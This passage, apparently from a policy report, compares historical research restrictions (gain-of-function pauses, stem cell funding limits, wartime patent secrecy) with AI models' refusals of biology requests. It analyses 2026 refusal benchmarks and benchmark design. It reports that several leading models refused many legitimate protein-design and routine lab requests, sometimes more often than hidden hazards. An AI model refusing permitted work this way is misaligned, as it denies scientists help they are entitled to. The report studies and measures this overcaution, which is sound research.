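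Official reviewers concluded that some of the burdensome requirements added little security. The National Research Council criticised the practice of counting vials, because a thief could take an invisible trace from one vial, grow it into a large culture within a day, and leave the count unchanged. Keeping these inventories also disrupted research. In 2009 the Army's infectious disease institute suspended its select agent work to redo its inventory after finding problems with its records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*. The Council also objected to applying the same security to more than 80 agents of very different risk. The government later shortened the list from 79 agents to 66 and created a top tier with stricter rules, as *Trimming tiers*, a review of the list's history, explains. The extra security costs of the top tier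 led several laboratories to give up their registration.

### What carries over to AI restrictions

The cost figures from the select agent rules do not apply to AI restrictions. A laboratory that isn't registered cannot lawfully hold a select agent, so it can only study another organism or pay a registered laboratory to do the work. When one AI model refuses a scientist's request, the scientist can often get an answer from another within minutes. Much of the select agent burden also came from large fixed costs at a few hundred institutions, whereas AI blocks place small burdens on far more people. A developer can also undo a block, as Anthropic partly did two months after launching Fable 5, but nobody can recover a unique strain after a laboratory destroys it.

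The institutions most likely to give up work with select agents were often those for which it was a small part of the job. Public health and veterinary laboratories run many kinds of test in the same rooms, so they would have had to get security clearance for nearly all their staff. Contract research companies could spread the same cost over many clients, and they continued the work. If AI developers rely on similar personnel checks, hospitals and small firms that need restricted AI capabilities a few times a year may never apply for access, while specialised virology laboratories will. A survey of approved users would then miss many of the people who lost access.

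The funding problem applies most directly to AI. AI models are improving and biologists are using them more while developers change the restrictions. Total output could therefore rise under a restriction that harms research, as it did for anthrax, and output per dollar spent on AI could fall under a restriction that does no harm. *Klebsiella* was a weak comparison because it did not share in the funding surge. A better comparison for AI would be scientists who gain the same new models but whose questions rarely trigger the filters, which is the idea behind a difference-in-differences study. It will be harder to establish when restrictions changed than it was for the select agent rules, because Congress passed those laws on public dates and developers can adjust a filter at any time without announcing it. Outsiders may not know which months came before a change and which came after.

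## Reading the evidence from research pauses, funding bans and secrecy orders

Several other restrictions on research began and ended on known dates, or affected some scientists but not similar ones, so their effects are easier to separate from other changes than the effects of the select agent rules. For security reasons, the US government paused funding for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous and ordered wartime inventors to keep patent applications secret. Two other cases, a limit on funding for stem cell research and patent restrictions on laboratory mice, had ethical and commercial motives, but they are useful because economists measured their effects with unusually good comparison groups.

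### The gain-of-function pause of 2014 to 2017

On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research. Safety incidents at government laboratories had prompted a review of the risks and benefits, according to the National Institutes of Health notice *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The pause covered experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. It applied to every influenza virus, not only the deadliest strains. Contract work had to stop, but the pause was voluntary for grant holders, according to a question-and-answer document from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

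Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause affected 21 projects and lasted until December 2017. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, said that 10 of the 21, all on influenza or MERS, had received exceptions during the pause. He called the other 11 "probably obsolete", according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, and expected that scientists who wanted to resume them would have to reapply.

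These figures imply a total loss of between about 35 and 67 project-years. The 11 projects that never received an exception each lost about three years and two months, or 35 project-years in total. The other 10 together lost between almost nothing and 32 project-years, depending on when each exception came. The overall range is an uncertain measure of harm. A team that could continue the rest of its grant lost less than the full time, but a team whose project became obsolete lost all of the project's remaining value. The loss to everyone else may have been smaller if other scientists had made the project obsolete by answering the same questions.

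The exceptions also show how broad the original definition was. They included work on a version of MERS that infects mice more readily, according to BuzzFeed News' *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses*. Ordinary mice do not easily catch MERS, so scientists need an adapted virus or an altered mouse to test drugs and vaccines. Such work fits the definition of gain-of-function research, but its purpose is defensive. The government later judged that nearly half of the projects it had stopped could go ahead.

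Most evidence on what the pause delayed comes from the scientists it stopped. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, an influenza researcher, had government approval for more experiments on how bird flu spreads but had to pause them. He told NPR (2014) that continued pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs. He said this within a week of the announcement and had a stake in the outcome, so his forecast is only weak evidence of what happened later.

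In later interviews for a study carried by Pandora Report (2024), a biodefence newsletter, researchers described effects that a count of stopped projects would miss. They said several laboratory heads would not put trainees on gain-of-function projects, because another pause could delay a student's degree or first independent job. The researchers expected large laboratories with varied research to survive a pause, but thought one could be financially and scientifically devastating for a small laboratory with a narrow focus. The fear of another pause may therefore have discouraged work long after the government lifted the first one. Scientists also could not have known in advance how long the first pause would last. The government's advisory board on biosecurity was still revising its draft report, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016),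 19 months after the pause began.

Statistics are unlikely to show how much the pause reduced scientific output. If each of the 11 remaining projects would have produced two papers a year, the annual loss would be 22 papers, too few to notice among the thousands published on influenza. Comparing output during and after the pause wouldn't isolate its effect either, because the government replaced it with a stricter review in which applicants had to show that no equally effective alternative method was feasible.

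### The 2025 suspensions and the policy that followed

The second pause began with an executive order on 5 May 2025. A stricter oversight policy, written in 2024, was due to take effect the next day, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order required the White House science office to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, so some of the preparation was probably wasted. In June, NIH announced it would terminate "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain foreign countries and suspend other projects that met the definition.

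By July the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is usually treatable, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. But the order's definition included making a pathogen resistant to useful treatments, and the NIH flagged 12 of the tuberculosis awards on that ground. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies aimed to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it.

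The group opposes the suspensions, but the NIH's account supports part of its story. Staff at NIAID, the NIH's infectious disease institute, had reviewed the possible cases and removed those they judged not dangerous. The NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, then ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which the NIH said that the order required a list of everything that might fall under the definition, and that the staff had "inappropriately" shortened it. According to Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, the order returned nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list that the reviewers had considered safe. The agency's experts therefore considered roughly a quarter of the suspended projects false positives.

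Memoli sent the White House a list of another 172 awards for possible suspension. The scientists who held them could continue their work, but they had good reason to avoid hiring or starting long experiments. A count of suspended projects omits any work they put off because of this uncertainty.

The replacement policy was due in early September 2025. Two weeks after that date, Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised the NIH on the subject, told Reason (2025) that the White House had no practical reason to have missed the deadline. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful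 or transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, and making it resistant to treatment.

Research that "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes can still receive funding after a review. The scientist and a committee at her institution first write an analysis of the risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the scientist and committee write a fuller analysis with a plan for reducing the risk. A single national review body then aims to make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 days in an emergency or for national security. Every applicant for federal life sciences funding also has to state in writing whether her work falls under the definitions, which adds a little paperwork even for research far from the restricted area. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, is mostly exempt until someone plans to make the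 agent.

It is hard to tell in advance whether research poses a "substantial risk" or only a potential one. The policy deliberately replaced a list of agents with a definition based on risk. Scientists who fail to recognise and report banned research can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A cautious scientist may avoid permitted work if she has far more to lose from a wrong guess than to gain from one more experiment. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for tighter controls, said the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology objected more strongly in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, saying the broad categories would make it harder to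 respond to future outbreaks.

Even after the new policy, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, keeps the flagged projects suspended until the agency has its own rules and the national review body exists. In September, 40 projects were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance, which ended on 17 November 2026, but another gives them 180 days, which will end on 16 January 2027.

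If all 40 projects stopped in July 2025, they had lost about 47 project-years by September 2026, which is already within the range for the entire earlier pause. Nobody can yet say what results were lost, because papers take time to appear and the government was also terminating other grants and suspending funding to particular universities. Tuberculosis projects that the NIH never flagged would make a reasonable comparison group, since the wider cuts affected them too.

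### The limit on stem cell funding

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed. Research on newer lines remained legal but needed other funding. The reason for the policy was a moral objection to destroying embryos, not a fear of misuse.

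*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the policy's effect with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected one. The study matched early papers on embryonic stem cells with comparable papers in research that the policy did not touch. It then used citations to compare how US and foreign scientists built on each set before and after 2001. A general slowdown in US science would have affected both sets of papers, and a worldwide loss of interest in stem cells would have affected scientists in every country. A gap that appears only for US scientists working on stem cells is therefore much more likely to come from the policy.

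US output fell 35 to 40% below its expected level, not its earlier level. The two differ because stem cell research was growing fast. If US scientists wrote 100 follow-on papers in the year before the policy, and the comparison groups implied growth to 200, a shortfall of 35 to 40% would leave 120 to 130 papers. A simple before-and-after count would show growth of 20 to 30% and no sign of harm.

The gap was largest from 2001 to 2003 and then narrowed, although the limit stayed in force until 2009. Scientists therefore recovered mostly by finding ways to work under the restriction. Furman and colleagues found that researchers at elite US institutions and US researchers with foreign partners drove the recovery. Elite universities could more easily find private donors, and partners in countries with looser rules could work on the newer cell lines. State funding, such as the $3 billion that California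 voters approved in 2004, probably helped as well. For scientists at ordinary universities with no foreign partners, the loss probably lasted much longer than the national average.

Working around the limit was expensive even for those who managed it. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells, said he was limiting his effort in the field because the restrictions took time and resources from other work. Laboratories that used private money had to raise it and then set up a separate space with new staff, equipment and supplies, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. A count of papers leaves out this duplicated spending, so the recovery in output overstates the recovery in efficiency.

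The 35 to 40% figure describes a loss to the United States. The loss to the world was smaller if foreign scientists did some of the work instead. The figure also exaggerates the US shortfall if those scientists, who serve as the comparison group, sped up because their US competitors had slowed down. Something besides the policy, such as a shortage of usable cell lines, may have contributed to the first part of the gap, because many papers published in 2002 would have reported experiments that began before the policy.

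The baseline is debatable too. Furman and colleagues point out in an earlier draft that the 2001 policy also allowed the first federal funding of this research, so it gave scientists more money than the year before, when there was none. The estimated loss is relative to the growth expected if US research had kept pace with the comparison groups. When ITIF (2012), a US think tank that favours more public research spending, reported the result, it described the policy as a funding ban, which hides this choice of baseline.

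### Wartime secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. The orders barred inventors from disclosing their inventions or applying for patents abroad. The office cancelled the orders en masse when the war ended. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this episode to study the effects of secrecy on the firms subject to it and on later inventors.

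One test compares inventions that stayed secret for different lengths of time. A patent application filed in 1940 could remain secret for about five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Secret patents filed in 1945 later received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which summarises an earlier version of Gross's study. The 1940 patents therefore received about 13% fewer citations (1 − 1/1.15), or a little under 3% fewer for each extra year of secrecy. Since citations indicate that later inventors built on an idea, the gap suggests that some follow-on work never happened, even after the information became public.

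That comparison is only convincing if the two groups of patents were otherwise alike. Inventions from 1940 and 1945 differed in subject and in how quickly they became outdated, and the war changed what people were inventing. Comparing the trend with that of ordinary patents from the same years can account for some of these differences, but not for any specific to secret inventions, for example if the patent office chose more important inventions to keep secret as the war went on.

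Secrecy also changed what the firms worked on. Those that received many orders shifted their patenting away from the affected technologies until at least 1960, about 15 years after the orders ended. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time. In a later summary, Gross adds that the shift was strongest among firms outside the wartime research effort. Firms with military contracts could probably still sell a secret invention to the government, whereas the others could not bring theirs to market until the order ended.

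Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, particularly here. A firm that had learned that an application could bring a secrecy order might continue the same research but keep the results as trade secrets, so its patenting would shift without any change in its research. Demand for military technology also fell after 1945, which would have pushed the same firms towards other fields. The 15 years is therefore better evidence of a lasting change in firms' behaviour than of 15 years of lost research. The direction of the results is still consistent across several outcomes, and NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* reports the conclusion that secrecy "reduced follow-on invention and restricted commercialization".

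### Opening access to engineered mice

In the late 1990s, agreements between the NIH and the chemical company DuPont loosened a restriction on research. DuPont controlled patents on important kinds of genetically engineered mice, including a type prone to cancer, and academic scientists found its terms costly and restrictive. The agreements made these mice cheaper and easier for academics to use, but did not cover other engineered mice. DuPont's restrictions protected commercial rights and had nothing to do with security.

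*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked each mouse to the paper that introduced it, then compared how follow-on research changed for mice covered by the agreements that eased access and for mice that were not. Follow-on research on the covered mice increased significantly, and most of the increase came from scientists exploring a wider range of directions. The mice already existed when access became easier, so the increase could not have come from better mice.

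The published version of the study also found that easier access brought in new researchers. A survey of existing users during the restriction would have missed these people and the directions they later explored. In the formula for the cost of an AI restriction, the loss of their work belongs in D, the value of work never attempted.

A serious counterargument is that inventors may have less reason to create a research tool if they can't control access to it. Aghion (2016) calls this the "appropriability view" in *Économie de la science*, a set of lecture slides. On this view, early research pays off only when someone completes the applied stage, so inventors need to be able to capture that payoff. But the study found that scientists created no fewer new engineered mice after the agreements. Most of them were academics who wanted the mice for their own experiments, so the result may not apply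 to companies that invest in a tool to sell it.

An obvious weakness of this comparison is that the covered mice might have been growing more useful at the same time for scientific reasons, such as new techniques, and would then have become more popular even without the agreements. Similar trends in both groups of mice before the agreements make this less likely but can't rule it out.

### Which cases resemble an AI refusal

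The cases measure different things, so their effect sizes cannot be averaged or ranked.

| Case | Effect size | Duration | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014–2017 | 21 projects stopped, 10 of them later exempted | Just over three years for 11 projects | Influenza and coronavirus researchers, with small laboratories and trainees most exposed |
| Suspensions from 2025 | About 40 projects; effect on output not yet known | Still in force in September 2026 | Tuberculosis researchers, who ran about half the projects |
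| Stem cell funding limit (Furman and colleagues) | US output 35–40% below the expected level | Largest in 2001–2003, then narrowing | US scientists outside elite institutions and without foreign partners |
| Wartime secrecy orders (Gross) | About 13% fewer citations for the patents kept secret longest | Firms' patenting shifted until at least 1960 | Firms outside the war effort, and later inventors |
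| Mouse agreements (Murray and colleagues) | Significant rise in follow-on research once access opened | Restrictions eased in the late 1990s | Before the agreements, would-be new users and people with unusual ideas |

The mouse and stem cell cases most resemble an AI refusal because the research stayed legal, but scientists lost either affordable access to one tool or one source of money. A biologist whose AI model refuses to help can usually find a substitute much faster than a stem cell laboratory could raise private money and equip a second room, so the effect of an ordinary refusal on output is probably far below 35 to 40%. The effect could be larger for specialised work that only the most capable model can do.

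The stem cell case is probably a better guide to how losses from AI restrictions would be distributed than to how large they would be. Well-connected scientists recovered first, even though the rule had not changed. AI access programmes that depend on institutional agreements could likewise let well-connected researchers recover first. An average taken two years after a restriction began might then show little harm, even if some groups had barely recovered.

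The two gain-of-function pauses are less similar to AI filters because they stopped the experiment itself, whatever tools the scientist used, which a filter on one AI model rarely does. But the pauses led to similar mistakes. The MERS and tuberculosis projects matched a broad description of dangerous work, and officials or expert reviewers who looked at the details judged many of them acceptable. Anthropic's near-total biology block in June 2026 was similarly broad, but the company loosened it after two months, whereas the tuberculosis researchers had been waiting for more than a year.

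Secrecy orders are more like leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data than like a refusal. A scientist who is refused knows that she has lost something and can look for it elsewhere, but an inventor in 1943 could not search for a patent application that she didn't know existed. The wartime evidence also suggests that estimates of the harm to science should include the period after a developer removes a restriction. Biologists who move to other subjects or stop using AI may not come back when the filter changes, just as many of the firms in Gross's study did not quickly return to their old fields.

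## Measuring refusals with test questions

The historical cases can't be used to estimate b, the share of a scientist's AI-assisted tasks that a restriction blocks. Outsiders can't see a provider's logs, so they approximate b by sending models a fixed set of legitimate biology requests and counting the refusals. Three groups published such benchmarks in 2026. Most models answered nearly every legitimate request on one benchmark, but some leading models refused more than half on the other two.

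### What the three tests ask

Fifteen biologists with PhDs wrote the 542 questions in SecureBio's *BioTIER* by hand, and each question needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. SecureBio thinks models should refuse to answer 249 of them for almost everyone, because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses, and SecureBio wants models to refuse to answer these for the public but answer them for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are benign. The biologists wrote 60 of these to be close to dangerous topics. For example, one is about telling antibodies from a vaccine apart from those left by an infection. The other 84 cover ordinary biology, such as why an experiment keeps failing to recover any DNA.

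*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts in 47 matched triples. Each triple sets the same protein-design task for three targets. In one triple, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a human growth-factor receptor, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a toxin from *Staphylococcus*. Fixed rules assign each target to a risk tier. A human protein with no safety flags is benign. A protein is borderline if it comes from a pathogen that needs the second-highest level of laboratory containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. Toxins and select-agent proteins are dual-use. Because the task and most of the wording stay the same, a difference in refusals within a triple most likely comes from the target.

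The third benchmark, *BioSecBench-Refusal*, was built by the companies LatchBio and American Wetware to test AI agents on whole pieces of work. It has 61 routine tasks, each adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. Most tasks come with data files for the agent to analyse. The companies tested each model in one or two harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

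| | *BioTIER* | *RefusalBench* | *BioSecBench-Refusal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Single questions | Single questions | Multi-step agent tasks |
| Legitimate requests | 144 benign | 47 benign | 61 routine |
| Requests to refuse | 398 | 47 dual-use, plus 15 controls | 46 with a concealed hazard |
| Systems tested | 52 models | 19 models | 16 pairs of model and harness |
| Runs per request | 10 | 5 | 3 |
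| Legitimate requests refused, lowest to highest | About 0% to 24% | 0% to 92% | 7% to 74% |

### How often models refused legitimate requests

Most of the 52 models in *BioTIER* answered more than 98% of the benign questions when SecureBio tested them between April and July. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%, which SecureBio's summary, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, gives as 75%. The summary calls over-refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode", which is true if every model counts equally. But the 52 include GPT-3.5 Turbo and other old or small models that few scientists would now choose, and the models that refused most were among the strongest available at the time.

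SecureBio also argues that the cautious models mostly refused borderline questions rather than benign ones. Its detailed results only partly support this. Sonnet 4.6 refused 23 of the 60 borderline questions (38%) in at least seven of ten runs. It also refused 10 of the 84 ordinary questions (12%), including half of those on protein engineering, which is often enough for a biologist to notice.

The July results were soon out of date. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign questions on 29 October, far below the worst score in the original study. A week later, on 5 November, the same model answered 56.7%, so the share of benign questions blocked had fallen by almost a third. It refused about 99% of the hazardous questions throughout. The change came from provider-level blocks, which suggests that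 Anthropic had adjusted its filter. The company said a few days later that it had continued to reduce false positives.

Other models changed too, mostly in how they handled hazardous questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of them in May and 73.5% in July, after provider-level blocks first appeared. It still answered nearly all the benign questions, so a stricter filter does not necessarily block more harmless work. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the hazardous questions in early October and about 80% a month later. Most models continued to answer almost every benign question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its new model from November, gives a score of 97.2% for Beam and 97.7% to 100% for the comparison models.

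Across all three tiers, refusal rates in *RefusalBench* ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the benign prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third, and the remaining 13 refused 6% or less. Here too, only a minority of models over-refused, but the problem was far more severe in those that did.

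Refusal rates also depended heavily on the task. When the target was a harmless human protein, the four Claude models together refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. A structural biologist would therefore have been refused far less often than an enzyme engineer using the same model, and averaging the two rates would hide this difference.

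On *BioSecBench-Refusal*, every pair of model and harness refused at least 7% of the routine tasks, and the highest rate was 74%. Refusal rates on tasks with a concealed hazard ranged from 1% to 62%. Nearly every pair refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard, which is the opposite of what a safeguard should do. Most of these refusals were provider-level blocks.

Across the 16 pairs, the two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean they rose together in a perfect straight line. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that a single trigger, the surface text of a request, causes both kinds of refusal. But the correlation may largely reflect how cautious each company is, because the 16 pairs cover only ten models from four companies, and half of the pairs use a Claude model. A cautious company's models would refuse more of both kinds of task even if their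 filter distinguished between them fairly well. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence for their conclusion, because general caution can't explain it.

In a later LatchBio test, a newer version of Grok 4.6 refused more than half of the concealed hazards and completed more than half of the routine tasks, the only model so far to do both. Nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself rather than a filter. Earlier versions had done significantly worse.

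Refusals were also common in *BioSecBench-Function*, another LatchBio benchmark. Wang, Xu and colleagues gave newer models 111 tasks that involve working out from experimental data what a virus, bacterium or toxin does. OpenAI's models refused 31.4% of attempts and Anthropic's 24.6%, compared with 3.9% for Google's and 0.68% for xAI's. Wang and colleagues chose the tasks to measure ability, not to provoke refusals, though they accept that models may be right to refuse some of the dual-use ones.

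### Youden's J, and why a raw refusal rate misleads

A high refusal rate can mean that a model is good at recognising danger or that it refuses almost everything. Youden's J separates the two. It comes from diagnostic medicine, where it describes how well a test distinguishes sick people from healthy ones. For refusals:

J = (share of dangerous requests refused) − (share of benign requests refused)

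A model that refuses every dangerous request and no benign one has a J of 1. A model that refuses everything, nothing, or at random has a J of about 0. A negative J means that the model refuses benign requests more often than dangerous ones.

Suppose two models each receive 100 dangerous and 100 benign requests.

| | Dangerous refused | Benign refused | Overall refusal rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
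| Model X | 80 | 5 | 42.5% | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 |
| Model Y | 95 | 90 | 92.5% | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |

Y refuses 15 more dangerous requests than X, but also 85 more benign ones. Ranking the two by overall refusal rate makes Y look more than twice as safe, because that rate counts both kinds of refusal.

Real models differ in the same way. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate in *RefusalBench* but a J of only 0.038, because it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 had the best J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate, at 46.3%. A stricter policy can make J worse, as it did for Claude Opus. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt. Opus 4.7, two versions later, refused all the same prompts plus 23 more, 21 of them benign and two borderline. The overall refusal rate rose from 75% to 91%, while J fell from 0.671 to 0.234.

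J depends heavily on which requests count as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 control prompts, which ask for help with something plainly harmful and give no legitimate purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a J of 0.132 if the dual-use prompts count as dangerous and 0.922 if the controls do, which moves it from eighth place to second among the 19 models. Both figures are correct, because Gemini refused nearly all the plainly harmful requests but only 17% of the research requests about dangerous targets. Someone who thinks those research requests were legitimate would consider that close to ideal. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, the live leaderboard run by the company behind the study, ranks models by the control prompts, so its order differs from the paper's.

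J is also the wrong number to use in a formula for scientific cost. It gives a percentage point of wrongly blocked science the same weight as a percentage point of missed danger, although benign requests are far more common. Claude Opus 4.5 has a J of 0.671 and GPT-5.4 Mini has 0.379, so Opus is better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones. But Opus refused 32.9% of the benign prompts, almost eight times GPT-5.4 Mini's 4.3%. J helps to judge whether a safeguard is well targeted, but b in the estimator should be the refusal rate on legitimate requests alone.

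### Why the three tests disagree

The disagreement is clearest where different groups tested the same model.

| Legitimate requests refused | *BioTIER* | *RefusalBench* | *BioSecBench-Refusal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 57.9% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% | Tested, no separate figure |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 2% or less | 91.5% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.20 | 2% to 5% | 3.0% | Tested, no separate figure |

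Changes in the models over time explain some of the differences between studies, as the swing in Opus 5.5's results shows. They are unlikely to explain the difference between the GPT-5.5 figures, because SecureBio and Weidener et al. both tested that model in May 2026.

Multi-step tasks give a filter more chances to interfere. If a filter blocks each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it stops a task of n steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A filter that blocks only 2% of steps would stop 33% of 20-step tasks. In practice, the steps of one task share a subject, so a filter that allows the first step will probably allow most of the others, and the true figure should lie between 2% and 33%. The added chances of a block could explain much of the gap between single questions and agent tasks, but not the high rates in *RefusalBench*, which also uses single questions.

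The kind of question probably matters more there. SecureBio's benign questions tend to be short and conceptual, more so than its dangerous ones. Weidener and colleagues ask for practical protein design work in every prompt, including the benign ones. Filters seem to react to practical requests even when the subject is harmless. SecureBio's own work supports this explanation. In a report on an unreleased model, SecureBio noted that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in its tests of ability in pathology and molecular biology, although GPT-5.4 had answered about 98% or more of the benign questions in *BioTIER*. A scientist's questions about a difficult laboratory problem are probably more like those in the ability tests than like short conceptual questions.

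The groups also disagree about which requests are legitimate, and this affects the results more than any technical choice. Wintermute and colleagues treat a request for proteins that bind to a cobra toxin as routine, so they count a refusal as an error. Weidener and colleagues put the same kind of task in the dual-use tier, where a refusal raises a model's J. If all 141 of their prompts are legitimate research, as their wording implies, Grok 4.20's rate of wrongful refusals is 46.3%, not 3.0%, and the model with the best J no longer looks especially good for science. For each of its 149 dual-use questions, SecureBio similarly counts a refusal to an ordinary user as a success, although virologists ask such questions at work.

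All of these labels are open to question. Wintermute and colleagues say that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", and that they rely on journals having published the methods. A journal's decision to publish was a judgement about one paper, not about giving anyone step-by-step help. The labels also fit the outlook of the people who chose them. SecureBio exists to prevent biological catastrophes, and several AI companies helped pay for its benchmark, though it says funders had no role in the design. The other two benchmarks come from companies whose staff run into refusals themselves. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a co-author of *BioSecBench-Refusal*, calls his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering "one of frustration".

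Kimi K2.6's refusal of 91.5% of harmless protein-design prompts needs a different explanation, because in SecureBio's test the model answered almost every benign question and most of the dangerous ones. The two teams may have reached the model through different hosts, one of which added its own filter. Weidener and colleagues counted responses filtered by a host as refusals by the model. Treating 91.5% as a property of Kimi would be unwise until someone repeats the test through another host.

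An estimate of b should use labels and a mix of tasks that match the scientists in question. Suppose that 60% of a virology laboratory's requests concern human proteins, 30% concern pathogens in the borderline tier and 10% concern toxins or select agents, and that all of them are lawful. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0%, 54.0% and 81.7% of the prompts in those tiers, so it would block about 26% of the laboratory's requests (0.6 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 54.0 + 0.1 × 81.7). At the same refusal rates, it would block 3% of the requests from a cancer laboratory that studies only human proteins.

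### A checklist for a refusal benchmark

These points apply equally to building a benchmark and to judging someone else's.

1. Match each legitimate request with a riskier one. The two should differ only in the feature that makes one of them risky, so that length or style can't explain a difference in refusals. Weidener and colleagues checked that their tiers did not differ in prompt length and that no technical term appeared in only one tier. The routine and hazardous tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* form two sets but not individual pairs, so some of the gap between them may come from differences in subject.

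2. Include requests that every safe model should refuse. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts at the control prompts. Their near-zero refusal rates on benign prompts therefore reveal nothing about the cost of safeguards, because they barely had any. Controls also help to confirm that the scoring method can recognise a refusal.

3. Repeat each request, but base the margin of error on the number of different requests. Repeats show whether a model is consistent. They do not make up for a small set of questions. When Opus 4.7 began refusing 23 more prompts, it did so in almost every one of the five runs, so the extra runs added little information. With n different requests and a refusal rate of p, the 95% margin is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For Opus 4.5, which refused 33% of 47 benign prompts, that is about 13 percentage points either way,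 twice as wide as the published interval, which treats all the runs as independent. For Sonnet 4.6 on the 144 benign questions in *BioTIER*, it is about 7 points. Comparing two models on the same prompts is more precise, since most prompts give the same result for both.

4. Score partial answers separately. Weidener and colleagues used five categories: a full answer, a partial answer, an indirect refusal that changes the subject or narrows the task, a direct refusal, and no usable response. Gemini 3.1 Pro directly refused 6% of the dual-use prompts. Adding indirect refusals makes it 17%, and adding partial answers makes it 81%. SecureBio counts a partial answer as an answer if it contains some of the substance that the user requested. Under the rules in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of what biology agents can do, a partial answer that cites safety concerns is a refusal. A scientist who receives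 half a protocol has lost something, but less than one who receives nothing, so neither rule captures the loss.

5. Log provider-level blocks and the model's own refusals separately. A provider can change its filter overnight, and a block also hides what the model would have done. The log should record failed runs too. About 10% of the 5,136 runs in *BioSecBench-Refusal* produced no usable result, and Wintermute and colleagues counted them as not blocked, so their rates may be slightly too low. If the provider uses a fallback, the log also has to show which model answered, or a weaker model's reply will look like a normal one.

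6. Send requests the way a scientist would, and record the set-up and the date. When Wintermute and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether an agent should accept each routine task, filters and the model together turned down 60%, compared with 44% when they simply asked for the work. The harness matters as well. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 refused 17% of attempts in Anthropic's own Claude Code and 9% in another harness, Mini-SWE-Agent. So do the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Amazon's Nova Pro refused nothing under three neutral or encouraging instructions and 87% of the same prompts when told to refuse if in doubt. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the user was a credentialed researcher made it refuse more of the benign prompts, 62% instead of 42%.

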